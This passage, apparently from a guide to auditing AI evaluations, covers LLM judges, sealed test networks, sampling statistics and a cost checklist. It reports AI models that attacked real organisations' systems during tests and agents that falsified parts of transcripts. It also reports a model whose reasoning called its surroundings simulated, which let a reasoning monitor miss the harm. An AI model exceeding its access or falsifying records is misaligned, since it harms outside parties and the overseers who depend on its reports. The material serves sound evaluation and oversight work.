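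A testing toolchain should count the summariser's refusals separately from the judge's. If the summariser refuses to summarise a report, that is a result, and the hospital has to decide whether it counts as a failure. If the judge refuses to grade a summary, or returns a verdict that the program can't read, the result is missing. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats unreadable verdicts, and what the program does with them, as part of a judge's reliability. If the program recorded every unreadable verdict as a pass, a batch would get a perfect score even when none of the judge's verdicts were readable.

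A testing toolchain should get its count of planned runs from a source other than the transcript folder, such as the bill for the model's use. Otherwise a missing folder goes unnoticed, as it did when one of METR's AI analysts left a large amount of data out of a chart. It should also store its records where the model under test can't change them. In the Hugging Face case, METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale.

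### Is the environment sealed?

In many tests of hacking ability, a model has to break into a fictional company on a private network. A mistake in the network settings can lead the model to attack real systems instead.

Irregular, a security testing company, built tests for Anthropic in which Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, although it did. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither company knew this until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past runs in July. In six of them, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then hadn't noticed.

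The review itself missed an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, the company found a set that its search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This turned up the same four incidents and no others as serious.

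A Meta model also broke into another company's systems after a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). One supplier's mistake can affect several developers, so each developer should do its own check of the test environment. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* announces a white paper meant to help the industry run such tests securely.

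The basic check is to try to reach outside addresses from inside the test environment. Every attempt should fail except the connection to the model. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside testers to verify this before every evaluation. Testers should also have the model look for ways out, under close supervision and with no internet connection. If any unexpected connection succeeds, all runs should stop. Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests the day it found transcripts that suggested internet access.

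Anthropic also wants prompts to state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). If a model is falsely told that it has no internet access and then comes across a real company's website, it has a reason to think the site is fake.

Testers sometimes allow internet access on purpose. AISI did so to let agents download tools, and in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, and staff shut everything down within about an hour. AISI now wants testers to justify internet access each time, and is adding monitors that can block an action during a test.

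A monitor needs evidence from sources other than the model under test. Anthropic tried out new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, but they would have missed the most serious of the company's incidents. In that run, Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, so the monitor assessed that nobody was being harmed. A log of network connections would still show that the model had reached the real internet.

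Someone also has to understand an alarm and have the authority to act on it. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents using the internet when they weren't supposed to. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't realise what the May finding meant, and tests resumed after a partial fix. Every rule for stopping a test should therefore name the person who applies it.

### Does the grader still work?

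Testers can check a judge by mixing answers with known verdicts into every batch. Suppose the hospital's judge normally catches 90% of dangerous omissions, and each batch includes 50 summaries known to have one, so the judge should catch about 45. If the hospital stops whenever the judge catches fewer than 40, a judge still working at 90% will cause a false alarm in about 1% of batches. The rule would detect a drop to 70% in about 92% of batches, but a drop to 80% in only about 42%. Each batch should also include summaries known to be good, since a judge that fails everything would catch all 50 bad ones.

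These controls matter even when testers change nothing, because a company that hosts a judge model can update it without telling them. AI Verify Foundation recommends continuous monitoring for such "silent failures".

When the hospital changes the judge, the prompt or the model under test, it also needs a fresh calibration set, because the old error rates may no longer apply. If staff rewrote the prompt to fix the judge's errors on the old set, the judge will look more accurate on that set than it is.

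Norman and colleagues condense their study of 21 judges into a Minimum Viable Validation Protocol. Before using a judge, testers should:

1. Report kappa, or a similar measure that corrects for chance, as the main result alongside raw agreement.
2. Show each pair of answers in both orders and measure how far the first answer's win rate is from 50%.
3. Repeat the test at least three times at temperature zero, without letting the system reuse stored answers.
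4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on people's preferences and one on correct answers.
5. If repeatability is above 0.95, check that the position bias from step 2 is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

The last limit is more lenient than it looks. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in both orders, never declares a tie, and on 20 pairs always picks the answer shown first. The answer shown first wins 120 of the 200 comparisons, or 60%, which gives a bias of 0.10 even though order decided a fifth of the pairs. If the judge always picked the answer shown first on ten of those pairs and the answer shown second on the other ten, its bias would be zero. Testers should also report how many verdicts change when the answers swap places.

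The protocol is a reasonable minimum, but it doesn't set a lowest acceptable kappa, and it relies on benchmarks instead of the testers' own cases. A judge could do well on it and still fail to notice when allergies are missing.

### RAND's harness for testing judges

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents free software from RAND that tests a judge on a user's own task. A language model takes answers with known verdicts and alters them. Some alterations should change the verdict, such as rewriting a safe response so that it breaks the rules, while adding blank lines, rewording the text or making it longer should not. A second model checks the altered answers, and a person can accept, edit or reject each one. The software then counts how often the judge gives the expected verdict.

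Dev and colleagues tried this on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. FORTRESS and HarmBench ask for a yes-or-no verdict on whether a response is harmful, while PERSUADE asks for a score from 1 to 6 for a student's essay. The table shows the average share of expected verdicts across the four judges:

| What the judge saw | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
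| Unaltered copies | 83% | 68% | 38% |
| Changed spacing or indentation (three tests) | 73–83% | 50–62% | 35–53% |
| Reworded answer | 58% | 72% | 60% |
| Longer answer | 65% | 77% | 43% |
| Answer rewritten to reverse the right verdict | 50% | 63% | not tested |

These results don't support the paper's description of the judges as robust on the two yes-or-no tasks. On FORTRESS, the judges gave the expected verdict for only half of the reversed answers, no better than chance. The paper also concludes that layout generally disturbs judges more than changes of meaning do. On HarmBench, layout changes lowered the score by 7 to 18 points compared with unaltered copies. But on PERSUADE, the judges did about as badly on unaltered essays as on those with layout changes, so layout probably wasn't the main cause. An exact match is also a harsh standard for a six-point scale. On essays that a model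 wrote to fit each score, the judges were off by only 0.2 to 0.5 points on average.

These results are preliminary, because most of the tests used only ten answers. A judge that gets five of ten right could have a true accuracy anywhere from 19% to 81%. Ten answers are therefore too few to rank judges, even though Llama 4 Maverick had the highest average on both yes-or-no tasks and cost about a twentieth as much per accuracy point as Claude Sonnet 4.5. A hospital that uses the harness should give it a few hundred summaries and always include unaltered copies for comparison.

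The judge's reasons can conflict with its verdict too. When Sonnet 4.5 graded agents' transcripts, its scores often didn't match its written reasoning, so Dev and colleagues replaced it with Claude Opus 4.5 for that task. Testers can check for this by reading a few dozen verdicts alongside the reasons.

### What did the report miss?

Every factual claim in a report should link to the transcripts behind it. Before release, someone who didn't write the report should pick 30 claims at random and check them against the linked transcripts. If any of them lacks support, the team should check every other claim in the report.

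People often read only the cases that a judge has flagged, since most of the rest are fine. This can reveal false alarms but not the cases the judge missed. Suppose the judge flags 600 of 10,000 summaries and physicians confirm that 450 of them are dangerous. The judge's sensitivity is 90% if it missed 50 other dangerous summaries and 50% if it missed 450, but the physicians can't tell which is true because they see the same 600 summaries either way.

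They therefore need to read a random sample of the summaries that the judge passed. If they read 300 of the 9,400 and find three dangerous ones, the judge probably missed about 94 in total, which puts its sensitivity at 83%. This estimate is rough, with a 95% interval of about 19 to 270 missed. The hospital should set a limit on missed cases beforehand and hold back the report if the upper end of the interval exceeds that limit.

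When faults are very rare, a random sample may contain none. Testers can then plant some, as in an auditing game, and count how many the toolchain finds. Dev and colleagues edited 16 agent transcripts so that each contained a violation. Three judges caught 14 and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Planting the violations took more work than expected. People had to correct 14 of the 16 transcripts, mainly because the safety training of the model that wrote them interfered.

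A result on planted flaws applies only to similar flaws. Anthropic's large scan found all four incidents the company already knew about, which is encouraging. But a scan that finds only half of all incidents would find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic designed its scan after seeing those incidents.

If a language model reads the transcripts first, NIST advises giving it concrete examples of what to look for and what to ignore. NIST still expects evaluators to read some transcripts themselves.

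The human readers also need checking. When Anthropic reviewed the environments it uses to train models, it flagged more than 10% of them for faults such as broken tasks. It also found that people had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use for longer. A second person should recheck a sample of the dismissed warnings.

### What does a pass support?

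Suppose the hospital tests 300 summaries and finds no dangerous omissions. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The hospital can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. If the system summarises 100,000 reports a year, up to about 1,000 of those summaries could still be dangerous. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases without a failure. A single failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

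The calculation assumes the cases are independent. If the 300 reports are 60 originals with four near-copies each, the bound could be as high as about 5%.

It also assumes correct grading. If the judge catches only half of the dangerous omissions, the bound doubles to 2%. If it can't detect one kind of omission at all, the test gives no bound for that kind, however many cases the hospital adds.

Finally, the bound covers only cases like those tested. If all 300 reports were typed, the bound doesn't apply to scans of handwritten notes. Anthropic's pre-release audit of its models didn't reveal behaviour as serious as that in the four incidents. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world and that couldn't be solved within its limits.

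Three hundred cases are also far too few to find something as rare as the original three incidents. Those incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, so a random sample of 300 would have had about a 1% chance of including any of those runs.

### A checklist and its cost

| Check | When | Stop or hold back the result if |
|---|---|---|
| The grader passes a reference solution and fails an empty answer | An item or its grader changes | Either verdict is wrong; remove the item |
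| A second expert labels 100 random items | Each new version of the test set | Wrong labels could decide the result |
| Compare scores on old and new items | Each new model under test | Memorisation looks likely; use the new items only |
| Account for every planned run | Every batch | Counting the missing runs as failures changes the result |
| Try to connect to the outside | Before every evaluation | Anything not on the allowed list responds |
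| Monitor actions and network traffic | Throughout each run | The model exceeds its limits |
| Include known good and bad answers | Every batch | The judge gets too many wrong |
| Swap the order, repeat, reword and reformat | Each new judge or prompt | The changes in verdict could alter the result |
| Calibrate on fresh human labels | Each new judge, prompt or model under test | The corrected score could fall below the pass mark |
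| Read random cases that the judge passed | Every report | The judge may have missed more than the limit |
| Plant flaws | Each new judge or prompt | The toolchain finds too few |
| Trace 30 random claims | Every report | A claim has no record behind it |

These checks mostly take people's time. For the hospital, 100 relabelled items, 200 calibration summaries, 300 unflagged summaries and 30 traced claims make 630 readings, which take about 32 hours at three minutes each. Many tests in the Singapore pilot took 50 to 100 hours in total, so the checks would add roughly a third to two-thirds to the hours for a test of that length. They add modest computing by comparison. Judging the 200 calibration summaries five more times takes 1,000 verdicts, a tenth of the number needed to grade 10,000 summaries once.

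If the hospital also wants to choose between several judges, it needs separate labels for that choice. Zhu and colleagues set aside a third group of labels for proposing which panels to try.

An airport chatbot that gives opening hours doesn't need all of this. Counting the runs, trying an empty answer and testing the network connection take minutes once someone has written the code, so every team should do those. The airport could read 50 unflagged conversations instead of 300, as long as it reports the wider margin of error.

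### Where does the checking end?

Every check on this list relies on something that could be wrong. For example, the calibration set used to test the judge relies on physicians' labels. A second physician can check those labels, but may disagree with the first.

The chain can end at a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the output, such as whether a program passes its tests, or whether a connection from the test environment reached an outside address. Another is whether the hospital's allergy list includes penicillin, although the person who typed the list may have made a mistake. Sometimes the fact is only available later, as when a patient's next examination shows whether the advice to wait three years was sound.

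A chain can also end by agreement. If the hospital adopts a published guideline as its standard, a recommendation is correct when it follows the guideline. Two testers can then reach the same verdict, though the guideline itself may turn out to be medically wrong.

Some questions have no agreed answer to check a judge against. Good physicians disagree, for example, about whether a summary is too alarming for an anxious patient, and asking a third physician only adds another opinion. The hospital can report how often physicians disagree, but it can't measure a judge's accuracy more precisely than that disagreement allows.

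Establishing what a model believed is even harder. In July, Anthropic wrote, based on Claude's own reasoning, that Claude had attacked real companies because it believed they were part of the exercise. In September, after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and examining the models' internal activity, Anthropic concluded that the reasoning had been biased towards that belief and that it shouldn't have relied on Claude's word alone. The evidence from the internal activity was weak, and nobody has an independent record of what the model believed to compare it with. The decision to seal the network doesn't depend on what the model believed, though. Anthropic thinks none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.
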